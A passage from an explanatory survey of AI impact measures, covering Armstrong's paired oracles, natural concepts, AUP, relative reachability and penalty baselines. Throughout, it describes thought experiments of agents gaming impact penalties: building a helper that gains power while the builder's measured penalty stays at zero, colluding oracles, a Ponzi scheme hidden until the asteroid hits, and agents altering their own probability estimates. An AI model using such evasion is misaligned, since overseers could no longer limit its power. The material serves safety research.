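Erasures also have drawbacks. The oracle learns only from them, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle must be asked about 100,000 questions to learn from a thousand. After an erasure, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. That rule would be hard to keep in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by placing them only in the world model the agent plans with, so the design depends on that model being good enough.

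Two AIs have a clearer advantage when the operators have to divide an answer anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who trust messages of up to 5 binary digits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 digits. They could ask two oracles for 5 digits each. If they can't check the first half before they get the second, the oracles may collude to write a dangerous 10-digit message that gets both released. Alice and Bob have no motive to collude. Whenever Bob's half arrives, Alice's utility is C whether or not the message releases them.

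For the asteroid task, one oracle in a secure box looks simpler, provided a telescope can check its answer. Alice and Bob are more useful when nobody can check the separate parts of an answer.

### Harm that the asteroid would erase

In the worlds that count for Alice, the asteroid almost certainly hits, so Alice isn't penalised for harm that would have appeared only afterwards. A commenter gave the example of an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware. To keep its impact low, the AI sells only to people who would have saved the money anyway and won't want it back before the asteroid arrives.

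Suppose the extra hardware would raise Alice's chance of getting x right from 99% to 99.9%, and the scheme would collapse in two years. If the asteroid is due in a month, the collapse never happens in the worlds Alice's objective counts, because the asteroid hits first. Alice gains 0.009 in expected u and incurs almost no penalty as long as the scheme stays inconspicuous for that month. In reality, Bob supplies y, the laser hits, and two years later the savers lose their money. Something much worse than fraud could also have no noticeable effects for a month.

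The problem is most severe if the impact is certain. If the asteroid had a 10% chance of missing the Earth by itself, the scheme would collapse in a tenth of the worlds that count. R would be about 0.1 and the penalty about 10, far more than the extra hardware is worth. The XOR version avoids the problem unless a catastrophe is due for some other reason, because the world carries on when Bob is off. The danger comes from using the method to prevent the end of the world, which is why the example was invented.

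### An AI that suspects a trick

Some commenters expected the AI to realise that it was being tricked. One thought that it would give a wrong coordinate if it considered a trick likely enough. Another thought that an AI that can't trust what people tell it might decide to kill everyone and then do nothing, as the only way to be sure that nobody could trick it into having a large impact again.

Both objections apply only if the AI wants to have a low impact in the actual world and people have deceived it about what that world is like. Alice doesn't have that goal, and the designers don't need to deceive it. They can explain the whole plan, including Bob, and Alice will still give the correct x, because it gets C in every world where the plan works.

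The objections are more serious if the designers make a small mistake. Suppose a flaw makes Alice's utility differ by 0.00001 between two actions when Bob is on. Bob is almost always on, so the flaw contributes about 0.00001 to the difference in expected utility. The intended objective counts only one time in a million, so it contributes at most about 0.000001 to the choice between giving x and saying nothing. The flaw would outweigh the objective tenfold. If the flaw were a slight aversion to saving the planet, Alice would refuse to help.

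Designers can reduce this risk by making the condition less rare. If each AI stays off 1% of the time, the intended objective contributes about 0.01 and the same flaw hardly matters. But the laser then misses about 2% of the time, which is a large risk when the planet is at stake.

### What a correct answer can still do

Kosoy had pointed out that nobody needs such an agent if they have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid. Someone replied under Armstrong's post that the asteroid was only an example of an interesting way for two uncoordinated AIs to keep their impact low, not a serious plan. That is fair, but the method would then be meant for problems that nobody has formally modelled, and those are subject to Kosoy's second worry that even a "correct" coordinate might have unintended effects.

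Alice's penalty covers part of this second worry. If moving the laser to some x-coordinate would cause a disaster by itself, it would do so even with Bob off, so R would include it. But if the disaster needs both coordinates, neither AI counts it. For example, a direct hit might break the asteroid into pieces that destroy several cities. Alice and Bob wouldn't have chosen that outcome, but their objectives give them no reason to avoid or mention it.

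The XOR version has the same gap. If the true answer to a question is a recipe for a weapon, the two AIs will deliver it, since each half is harmless without the other. Splitting the task removes the AIs' motive to misuse the answer, but people must still judge whether the answer is safe to have, as they must with an open output channel.

### Robots that can see each other

The design also requires that Alice never observe Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein consider two robots that have to walk to the laser and aim it by hand. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. If Alice sees Bob crossing the yard, the only worlds that still count are those in which Bob is off and something else explains the sight, such as a faulty camera, a hoax or a simulation. Alice will then act as if one of these explanations were true. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour becomes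 undefined and that they probably won't act as low-impact laser aimers.

Tying the condition to the noisy wire would make the behaviour more predictable but no more useful. Alice would then care only about worlds where the gas overwrote Bob's switch-on code. On seeing Bob, Alice would act as if the gas had written the same code by chance, and so treat Bob as really on. The correct x would now save the planet in those worlds, so Alice would withhold it. Bob, having seen Alice, would withhold y, and the asteroid would hit. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to adapt the design to mobile robots, which required controlling the concepts the AIs use to define their robots' goals.

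## Failures through artificial concepts, helper agents and groups

Alice and Bob can aim the laser only while neither sees the other. To let them move around, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice form general concepts of low impact for the case where Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world", and build those concepts into a robot that walks to the laser. The robot would have to apply the same concepts in the real case, where Bob is on.

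Alice's objective doesn't ensure this, and Armstrong's *High impact from low impact continued* calls that a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice gets no penalty for the "something else" because Alice's objective ignores every world in which it happens.

### Rules that are safe in only one case

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. The rule describes low impact well when the other AI is off. Designers want to exclude such rules without defining safe behaviour, because if they could define it, they wouldn't need low-impact rules.

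*The president didn't die* looks for a way to do this, using a public event in place of the second AI. An AI is known to behave safely if the US president dies on 1 April, and its designers want it to behave just as safely if the president lives. If the vice president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office, the rule "if the vice president becomes president, launch a coup" is safe in both cases. But for an AI that assumes the death will happen, this rule is equivalent to "launch a coup on 2 April", which is dangerous if the president is alive.

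Armstrong describes several fixes that fail. Designers could stop the AI from using the president's fate in its decisions, but it could use the news reports instead. They could make it believe the president was dead whatever the evidence, but then it would take each sign that the president was alive as evidence of a larger conspiracy, until it began to doubt the laws of physics. Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI keep accurate models and change this one fact just before each prediction. If the death would certainly have led to nuclear war, this AI would plan as if Paris were a crater while walking around the intact city. If it saw an army barracks, it might start digging for the remains under imaginary rubble.

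The last attempt defines the AI's values only in terms of other variables, such as whether a nuclear war is happening. This works if the variables are sensible. But the AI could use a variable whose value is "nuclear war" if the president died and "peace" if not, so designers need a way to exclude artificial concepts.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes a concept artificial. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two claims predict different colours for the next emerald.

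We can't reject grue just because its definition joins two unrelated conditions. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, someone who started with grue and bleen would have to define green the same way, as grue if observed before now and bleen if not.

Armstrong argues in *Green emeralds grue diamonds* that a concept is natural or artificial only relative to the evidence that a world provides. On Earth, people can see that an object in a lit basement is green without learning the time, and they can read a clock without learning any colours. They practically never learn that something is "currently grue" without knowing both. Armstrong imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green until the blue sun comes up, and then blue. People could identify grue objects with a simple hardness test, and grue would be a useful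 everyday word.

*Grue bleen and natural categories* turns this into a formula. Let Y be the event that a concept must not secretly depend on (Bob being on, or its being daytime), Z the concept, and e a piece of evidence. The formula uses the quantity

L = log [ P(Y and Z | e) × P(not Y and not Z | e) / ( P(Y and not Z | e) × P(not Y and Z | e) ) ]

L measures how strongly Y and Z are related given the evidence. Z counts as natural if L has zero variance, meaning that its value is the same whatever the evidence. Y and Z may be related, as long as no evidence changes the relationship.

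The table shows how this works for an object that is equally likely to be green or blue, seen at a time equally likely to be day or night. "Grue" here means green by day and blue by night. The last two columns give the ratio inside the logarithm.

| Evidence | Day, green | Day, blue | Night, green | Night, blue | Ratio for green | Ratio for grue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
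| A clock makes day nine times likelier than night | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| A glimpse makes green nine times likelier than blue | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 81 |

The ratio for green stays at 1. The ratio for grue rises to 81 after the glimpse, because once you know the colour, you know that the object is grue if it is day and not grue if it is night.

In practice the variance is never exactly zero, because someone could always write a sentence that links an object's colour to the time of day without giving either. Armstrong found no principled way to decide how low it should be. He suggested requiring that no other concept match Z in one of the cases and have a lower variance, but he wasn't sure this captured what he meant. A powerful AI could also change which evidence is available, for example by hiding objects in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing bleen detectors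 everywhere. So when he applied the idea to the asteroid, he based the test on a theoretical random sample of space at the moment the AIs start, which they can't tamper with.

### A cap on how far probabilities may swing

Natural concepts alone wouldn't make the robot safe. Alice designs it to behave well in situations that are likely when Bob is off, but it may still misbehave in very rare ones, and some of these could be common when Bob is on. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* therefore lets Alice define the robot's goals only with variables whose probabilities don't depend too much on Bob. For every combination of their values, the probability with Bob on must be between 1/100 and 100 times the probability with Bob off. If the robot misbehaves in one case in a million with Bob off, it then misbehaves in at most one in 10,000 with Bob on.

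The cap also covers the case where the robots see each other. A sighting of Bob's robot is almost impossible if Bob is off, so its probability changes by a factor of far more than 100, and Alice can't refer to it in her robot's goals. Her robot should therefore walk past Bob's and aim the laser as planned. The rescue must also stay within the cap, so Armstrong assumes an imperfect laser that makes a collision only about ten times less likely.

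One commenter objected that a robot whose goals can't depend on Bob also can't rely on Bob's absence to conclude that aiming is low impact. Armstrong agreed that giving the correct coordinate and having a low impact are in tension when Bob is on, but said the construction was meant to extend both to that case anyway.

In another exchange, a commenter suggested that Alice could give the robot the goal of creating one exact piece of source code. The goal looks natural because whether that code exists has nothing to do with Bob, but the code could be a superintelligent AI that starts a nuclear war if Bob is on. Armstrong answered that the goal would fail the test, because a later nuclear war would be evidence that the code existed if Bob was on but not if Bob was off. The commenter replied that "output the correct y-coordinate" fails in the same way, since a laser hitting the asteroid is evidence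 of a correct y only if the correct x arrived too. During the discussion, Armstrong conceded that they might have found "the fatal flaw".

He tried to save the design with the cap. Alice couldn't use "the laser hits the asteroid" as a variable, but could use "the asteroid hits the Earth", because its probability changes by only a factor of ten. The cap, rather than the test for natural concepts, therefore determines which variables she can use. It also allows the risk of nuclear war to rise by up to a hundred times, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 10.

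Armstrong then proposed reducing the cap from 100 to 2 and exempting the deflection. Let A be an announcement, a week later, that the asteroid missed. The restriction becomes

1/2 ≤ P(values | Bob on, A) / P(values | Bob off, A) ≤ 2

With this repair, the risk of war in the example could rise only to one in 500. But the repair conditions on an announcement, as Armstrong's stock-picking scheme does, so it depends on what else would be true in a world where the asteroid missed by luck. It also limits how far a list of variables may move, and such a limit is itself an impact measure. The search for natural concepts was meant to extend an existing notion of low impact to a new case, but this repair requires another such notion.

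Armstrong was unsure whether the idea was sound. He expected the AI to do nothing if it couldn't find suitable variables, but if an artificial concept passed the test for natural ones, the AI's behaviour would be undefined. He later worked on the general problem of extending an AI's concepts sensibly to unfamiliar situations, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

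### A helper that holds the power

An agent with an impact penalty can misuse a subagent even when no second AI is involved. AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself could do, so they may not count the subagent's abilities.

Armstrong's *Appendix*, a 2020 post on how a subagent could get powerful, describes a robot at one end of a very long corridor that must get a blue button at the other end pressed. Alcoves along the wall would give it the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot needs two moves to reach an alcove and a third to teleport to the red button. Its Q-value for the red button is 0.9³, or 0.73. A step towards the alcove would raise this to 0.81 and a step away would lower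 it to 0.66, so with a heavy penalty the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove.

So far the penalty works, but the robot can avoid it by building a helper from materials lying nearby. While it builds, the robot's own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the alcove, so the Q-value stays at 0.73 and there is no penalty. The finished helper goes straight to the alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. The original robot stands still, and its penalty stays at zero.

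A powerful helper that carried the robot to the red button on request would raise the robot's Q-value. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a rule the robot can program into the helper to avoid this. If the robot heads for the red button, the helper must keep the robot's chances exactly as they would have been, but otherwise it can do what it likes. The Q-value describes what would happen if the robot headed for the red button. Since the robot never does, the rule affects the measurement without restraining the helper. In Armstrong's extreme version, the helper carries the original agent around inside a box and is programmed to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

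Designers could try to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but they would have to define a helper first. Armstrong compares a simple helper with a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and the helper can't because of its program. It is hard to say why the penalty should count what the helper could have done but not what the boulder could have done. One commenter compared this to deciding who is responsible when a couple's child breaks a vase, which depends on the child's age and much else, and doubted that a simple measure could settle it. Turner called responsibility a red herring and said that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

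### Why the helper hurts AUP more

The damage depends on both the measure and the baseline. Coarse graining is unaffected when the baseline is inaction from the start, because it counts a change in air pressure or share prices regardless of who causes it.

Relative reachability also still works when the robot builds a helper, because it penalises only losses. The robot and its helper can do at least as much together as the robot can do alone, so if the robot has lost nothing, neither has the pair. In one of Armstrong's examples, if the robot gives the only set of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that would go there when ordered, but then it hasn't lost the ability.

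AUP also penalises gains, but this part fails because the robot's Q-value stays at 0.73 however much the robot and helper could do together. The penalty still has some effect, because the robot's expected reward for reaching the red button would rise if the helper actually set about reaching it. But the penalty now restricts using a power rather than gaining it, so the helper may learn to teleport as long as it doesn't press the red button.

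Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the intent of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. A subagent interferes with AUP's aim of limiting an agent's power, but not with relative reachability's aim of preserving the agent's options. For low impact, it would have been better if subagents undermined relative reachability more than AUP.

Because AUP penalises losses as well as gains, the robot needs a helper that it controls to some extent but not too much. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card, so that you can always get more. Doing this for many auxiliary goals at once would be difficult, but Armstrong notes that a human managed it for the simple cases and that a superintelligent agent would have many more ways to try. The robot's penalty also only has to be lower than the penalty for doing the task directly.

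### How far the stepwise baseline is to blame

When Armstrong first compared the measures, Krakovna commented that he was mixing up the effects of the measure with those of the baseline. He agreed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Once the helper is running, the agent can stay inactive forever, which matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero under every measure, including coarse graining.

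| Measure | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse graining | A helper gives no advantage | No penalty once the helper is running |
| Relative reachability | A helper gives no advantage | No penalty once the helper is running |
| AUP | Limits what the helper does, but not the power it gains | No penalty once the helper is running |

Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses every delayed effect, so it isn't a fair test. With rollouts, the penalty covers anything the helper later does that affects the auxiliary goals. The robot in the corridor escapes the penalty because its auxiliary goal rewards only the robot for reaching the red button, and because the helper never goes there. Designers could choose goals that a helper is bound to affect. One such goal would be to reach any state other than the one just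 before the helper's creation. In a world where nothing else moves, that state would last forever without the helper, so a helper that did anything would trigger a penalty.

Armstrong accepted that rollouts help, but only because they turn the stepwise baseline into one of inaction from the moment the agent creates the helper. AUP then behaves roughly like coarse graining, and the helper can still learn to teleport. He added that the penalty the helper causes has to be larger than the penalty for any useful plan without a helper, and that an intelligent helper can control its effects on the auxiliary goals very precisely.

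Krakovna conceded that the change of baseline could give an agent a reason to create a helper. An agent driving along a winding road is penalised each time it turns the wheel, because each inaction rollout ends in a crash. If a helper drives instead, the agent is penalised only for creating it. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that still needed fixing.

### Turner's reply

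Turner welcomed the corridor example. He thought the agent had made the formal measure of its power no longer match its actual power, and he considered preventing this the main open challenge in measuring impact. He thought an agent's own power, unlike human values, should be possible to define cleanly.

Later in 2020 he proposed replacing the random auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. Because an agent usually seeks power to do its task better, he would penalise it for becoming better able to do that task. A helper could hide its power from a measure based on a red button, but this would be harder with a measure based on the blue button, because the agent built the helper to get that button pressed.

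Armstrong found a way round this too, using timing. The agent programs the helper to hold it back for one turn if construction finishes on schedule, and to start work immediately if it finishes a turn late. At each step, carrying on and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so building the helper incurs no penalty. After that the agent does nothing, and the stepwise penalty is zero as before. Turner basically agreed, but pointed out that people had declared AUP doomed several times over problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. He said he would be surprised if this one couldn't be fixed.

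Krakovna also objected that the new version sets the task reward directly against the penalty, so the agent might either do nothing or just maximise the reward, depending on the weight. Another objection was that it wouldn't prevent side effects that give the agent no power. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which makes the AI better at designing viruses, but not to causing the pandemic. Turner answered that he was trying to stop superintelligent systems from seeking power, and agreed that this version was unsuitable for problems like SafeLife.

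The corridor is a thought experiment, and no agent in the published AUP tests could build another agent. Still, the objection is serious for AUP, because penalising gains in power was its main advantage over relative reachability.

### Two AIs that would each replace the other

Several separately built AIs can defeat an impact penalty without any of them making a helper. Armstrong noticed the simplest case, which Yudkowsky describes. Two AIs have the same task and normally share the work, but if one stops, the other does all of it. Each compares the world in which it works with the world in which it does nothing. The two worlds are almost the same, because the other AI would have done the work instead. Each therefore counts as having no impact, although together they may change the world completely.

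A single AI could cause this by itself. During its first task, it could build a backup that would do exactly what the AI was going to do anyway. By the second task, neither would have any measured impact because of the backup. Designers could make the agent count the backup's effect on later tasks, but Yudkowsky warns that it would then have a reason to reduce its impact across tasks. It might try to get its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

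Small impacts can also add up. If 1,000 AIs each irrigate a farm with a thousandth of the same river's water, each has almost no effect, but together they drain the river. Armstrong had come close to this problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. To stop the mere success of a low-impact AI from counting as a large social impact, he suggested committing to a million experiments, so that any single run would make little difference. That would lower the penalty for each run, but not the significance of the million runs together.

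Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they output, as in the design for Alice and Bob. This fixes the backup case. If Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off, nobody does the work when Alice does nothing, so Alice is penalised for the full effect of doing it.

Indifference doesn't protect the river, because each of the 1,000 AIs would act as if the other 999 were off, and taking a thousandth of the water would then be harmless. The asteroid scheme relies on indifference to permit a large joint effect, so indifference can't rule out such effects in general.

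Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they have patched one problem without showing that there are no others. They would prefer a proof, because patching stops only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

### Side effects among today's agents

Groups of AI agents are now common enough for researchers to study these problems directly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes group failures that nobody could predict by examining any one agent. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself make things worse for the group. Its examples are code merge queues and shared computing clusters, which different people's agents already compete for, much like the river. Appointing one agent as leader can help, but when a group has formed by itself, there may be nobody who can appoint one.

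*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty for side effects. Agents working for one team asked another team's agents for favours, some of which could harm an absent third team. Penalising harm to the absent team cut the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty made the agents safer partly by making them less helpful, which is the trade-off that the weight μ was supposed to control.

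The researchers also tried an automatic check that alerted agents to errors caused by their earlier changes. One version identified the exact code responsible. The check seemed to help the agents keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so. Both methods required the experimenters to know what harm to the absent team would look like, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work without that knowledge.

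*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales each agent's penalty by a score for its responsibility for harm to the group. It proves that a large enough penalty keeps the harm below a chosen limit, and a stricter limit needs a larger penalty. This addresses the river example more directly than indifference does, because the system measures the total harm and then assigns responsibility to each agent. But the scores have to be accurate, and Armstrong's helper is designed to make its builder appear to have done nothing.

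### A penalty that the agent calculates itself

Armstrong and Levinstein still worry that the AI might lower R by altering its own probability estimates. Part of the defence is to define the estimates abstractly, as the result of a stated calculation. If the definition instead amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can change R by changing what is in the box.

The AI has to process its raw data before it estimates any probabilities, and other parts of the system may do some estimating that nobody planned. Even a careful definition of R could miss some of these steps. If R depends on the missed steps, the AI could lower R by altering them, without changing the official calculation.

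The same weakness appears when an AI passes its goal on to another agent. Armstrong explained in a comment that the helper in the corridor can have the same goal as the robot that built it, including the penalty. But the penalty still refers to the original robot's power, so the helper is almost unrestrained. It can lower the penalty further by weakening the original robot or giving it extra abilities, whichever keeps the measured value constant. So it isn't enough for a low-impact AI to want its successors to have the same goal if its penalty refers to the wrong agent.

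Armstrong and Levinstein trace the problem to the form of the goal. An agent with an ordinary utility function usually wants to keep it, because changing it would lead to outcomes the agent currently considers worse. The penalty R depends on the agent's own calculations as well as on the world, and they expect an agent with such a goal to change the goal if it can. Armstrong planned to study what such goals turn into when an agent can modify itself, and hoped to express low impact as an ordinary utility function.

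## Whether impact can be defined without human values

By 2019, Armstrong had spent years on low impact, corrigibility and similar ideas, and had run into much the same problem with all of them. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019) argues that designers can't define "change little" without saying something about what people value. But it also argues that designers need only part of human values, and that people mostly agree about that part.

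### Nuclear war and the yellow light

Armstrong imagines developers who say that their AI is low-impact because it can give only four outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the developers can't remember which.

Anyone would call the AI dangerous in the first case and harmless in the second. But suppose a utility function gives 100 points if no yellow light comes on in that room for an hour, and an enormous negative score if one does. Starting the war is the low-impact choice under this function. Armstrong agrees that the function is very stupid, but a purely formal definition cannot exclude it.

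One measure of impact takes the largest change in expected value across a set of utility functions. If the set contains every possible function, one of them places enormous value on whether a yellow light is on, so turning on the light gets an enormous penalty. Every other action also gets an enormous penalty from some function, so the AI does nothing. Taking an average doesn't help. For every function in the full set, there is another with the scores for starting a war and turning on the light swapped, so if all functions have equal weight, the two actions must get the same average penalty.

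Sensible values can cause the same problem. Armstrong's less artificial example is a benevolent utility function that gives the present much more weight than the future. By that standard, an AI that waits in its box is letting thousands of people die in agony, so even doing nothing has a large impact.

Armstrong makes the same objection to relative reachability, which protects vases by penalising irreversible changes. Every change is irreversible in some respect. A robot that crosses a room permanently alters the air's convection currents, and nothing in the formula makes a vase more important than a current. This problem doesn't arise in a gridworld because the designers included the vase and left out the air. Armstrong warns that a model's assumptions can include values in this way without anyone noticing, and that the problem appears when someone relaxes those assumptions.

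One commenter replied that the argument resembles a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method works well on every conceivable problem. People often solve practical problems despite such theorems, because real problems are not a random sample of conceivable ones. An AI with sensible concepts would probably never consider a utility function about yellow lights. Armstrong answered that this was his point, since somebody has to say which utility functions are reasonable. They also disagreed about how much certainty designers need, as the commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion.

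### A bucket beside a pool

In another of Armstrong's examples, the quickest route for a robot is to run through a shallow pool, kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The robot does the same thing in each of three cases, but how hard the damage is to undo depends on why people value the water. If it is just a bucket of water, the robot can easily refill it. If someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's adored husband took before he died, no one can replace it.

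Turner replied that the robot could walk round the bucket. Armstrong didn't think this worked as a general rule, because almost every action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move. In his view, the robot sometimes has to kick a bucket, and only people's preferences determine when it should.

Other commenters tried to distinguish the cases without using anyone's preferences. One suggested that AUP would do so by itself. If the salt mixture is useful for many goals and hard to recreate, spilling it lowers the Q-values for all those goals by an amount that roughly reflects the effort needed to replace it. Another argued that if the wrong salt balance would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot can predict that spilling the bucket will release a huge amount of energy, which an impact measure could count.

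Both suggestions would protect the industrial water but not the bath water. No reactor depends on the bath water, and a chemically similar mixture is cheap to make. The bath water is valuable only because one person is attached to it. Krakovna made this point in the same discussion, saying that a measure without information about preferences can't detect whether the water has sentimental value.

### How much designers would need to know

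Armstrong was optimistic because people disagree much less about low impact than about morality. "Don't needlessly smash the vases, but ignore the convection currents" is good advice by the standards of nearly every political, moral and cultural group. One account of low impact would therefore suit many different accounts of what is good, and must be easier to find than the right account of what is good. But Armstrong still expected finding it to be much harder than the formal part of the problem, which most researchers were working on.

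Naiff and Goel also think that designers have to specify which features of the world matter to people, and suggest three reasons why learning this should be easier than learning human values in full. One is that the AI needs accurate estimates only for small changes. If its impact limit is 1 and a takeover has a true impact of 1,000, an estimate of 50 would still rule the takeover out. Overestimating impact is also safer than underestimating it, because it only makes the AI somewhat less useful.

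One way to measure impact without defining human values is to track features that nobody values for themselves, as long as they change whenever something important does. People would consider the moon's disappearance a large impact mainly because it would affect other things. Armstrong wanted to monitor the temperature of Venus for a similar reason.

Finally, people with opposed values may agree about the size of an impact. Naiff and Goel's example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate, so an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This is reasonable for two people, but it brings back the yellow light problem when the group is large. Among eight billion people, somebody will think almost any action has a large impact, so the designers would have to decide whose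 estimates to ignore.

Designers may be able to get some of this information without asking people. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that infers what people care about from the state of the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. A house full of intact vases suggests that its owners have been careful with them, while people walk through convection currents all day, which suggests that they don't mind disturbing them. The same reasoning may help with the bucket. One commenter observed that people rarely leave something precious in a cheap container in someone's way. A robot that relied on this would usually be right, but it might be wrong about the bereaved wife.

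### Where the choices enter

Krakovna reached a similar conclusion about her own line of research. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, she said that a measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, crediting the point to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. She didn't think this mattered much. She described work on side effects as a search for "minimalistic value alignment", in which an AI might not do exactly what people want but would at least avoid catastrophes.

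Krakovna thought human preferences could enter an impact measure through the features it uses to describe the world and the weights it gives to different options. The description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can probably leave out the exact positions of the vase's molecules. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features while doing tasks for people, and that designers could then base the measure on them, but she had not yet tried this.

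Similar choices arise in every part of the design.

| Part of the design | What designers have to decide | A case where the answer depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Which changes the measure can register | Broken vases or altered air currents |
| Auxiliary goals | Which abilities to protect, and how strongly | Being able to use a vase or to rearrange dust |
| Default action | What counts as doing nothing | Letting go of a car's steering wheel or following the road |
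| Exemptions | Which results of the task to allow | Owners noticing that their cars are now pink |
| Penalty weight | How much impact the task can justify | Taking a quicker route or sparing the bucket |

Designers can make some of these choices without thinking about values, such as by picking auxiliary goals at random. But random goals still depend on how the designers describe the world. One commenter on the bucket example noted that a system that doesn't track salt levels can't be made to take them into account, so designers build in some preferences even by choosing what to describe.

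A measure that leaves values out also penalises good effects. The AI running Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant might discover how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no expense. People would want it to do so, but a measure that treats all changes alike would discourage it. AUP could distinguish good effects from bad ones if designers chose its auxiliary goals to reflect what they value. But they would then risk specifying those goals wrongly, and the penalty was supposed to make that kind of mistake less dangerous.

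Turner had a related reason for keeping values out. Impact measures are most useful if we fail to teach an AI human values, and a measure built on those learned values would probably fail too. He added that a measure which reliably captured good and bad changes would already solve alignment, because designers could tell an agent to optimise it. He has since withdrawn the list of requirements in which he made this argument, but it is still reasonable to worry that the values and the measure would fail together. This worry is less serious if the measure needs only rough values, since an AI that is wrong about vase colours can still know that people need food.

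Krakovna wasn't certain that learning an impact measure from human preferences would be easier than learning the preferences themselves. She thought a separate term for low impact might still help, because people could inspect that part of the agent's goal and see what the agent was trying to avoid. But she warned that a flawed measure could give designers a false sense of security and lead them to omit better safeguards.

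### Impact as a change in what someone can get

In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) thought that researchers searching for the right variables should have asked why people feel that something is a big deal, rather than how different the world was. A traffic jam matters a great deal to a commuter who is late, but hardly at all to anyone else. If the sun exploded, it would matter to almost anyone on Earth, whatever they wanted, but not to an alien asleep on a distant planet. Impact also depends on expectations. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would find it a big deal to learn that it wouldn't.

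Turner argues in *Attainable Utility Theory* that people feel an impact when they change their minds about how well they can get what they want. One reader worried that this was a tautology. Turner agreed, but said that almost all earlier work had overlooked it, because researchers started with vases and other objects and looked for ways to keep them unchanged.

Readers also tested the definition on difficult cases. In one, a taxi driver who doesn't care where she goes learns her passenger's address. One reader thought this had a large impact on her, since it changes everything she does for the next half hour. Turner thought it had none, because she can still get what she wants just as well. Another reader imagined the destruction of a planet that no one could have reached or helped, where joy and suffering had exactly balanced. That reader felt this was a big deal, but Turner felt only that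 he would have learned a fact. The definition therefore captures only one meaning of "impact". That may not matter for a safeguard meant to stop an AI from taking away people's ability to shape their future.

Turner argues that a definition of impact can depend on what someone wants without specifying what that is, because people with very different goals need many of the same things. He accepts Yudkowsky's argument that values are fragile. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. But people's ability to pursue their values is much less fragile. With energy, time, resources and competent helpers, they can build a good future whatever the details of their values turn out to be. If an asteroid destroys all of that, almost every goal becomes harder to achieve, including goals that no human has.

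This also gives a reply to the yellow light argument. Swapping the scores for the war and the light works because the utility functions depend only on the immediate outcome, but the two outcomes lead to different futures. Suppose people could want any one of 100 future states, and that they could still reach 99 of them after the yellow light came on but only 5 after a nuclear war. If a measure gives every goal equal weight, the light has ruined one goal and the war 95. This difference comes from how the world works and not from what anyone values, so swapping the scores doesn't remove it.

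The reply still depends on describing the future as 100 states. If the description also recorded the position of every air molecule, both actions would make almost every state unreachable, and there would be almost no difference between them. Turner objected that AUP doesn't need a list of molecules, because in realistic settings its auxiliary goals concern what the agent observes. Krakovna answered that AUP gives consistent results only across descriptions that already capture what people care about, and that designers who don't know people's preferences can't be sure they have such a description.

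### If disasters require power

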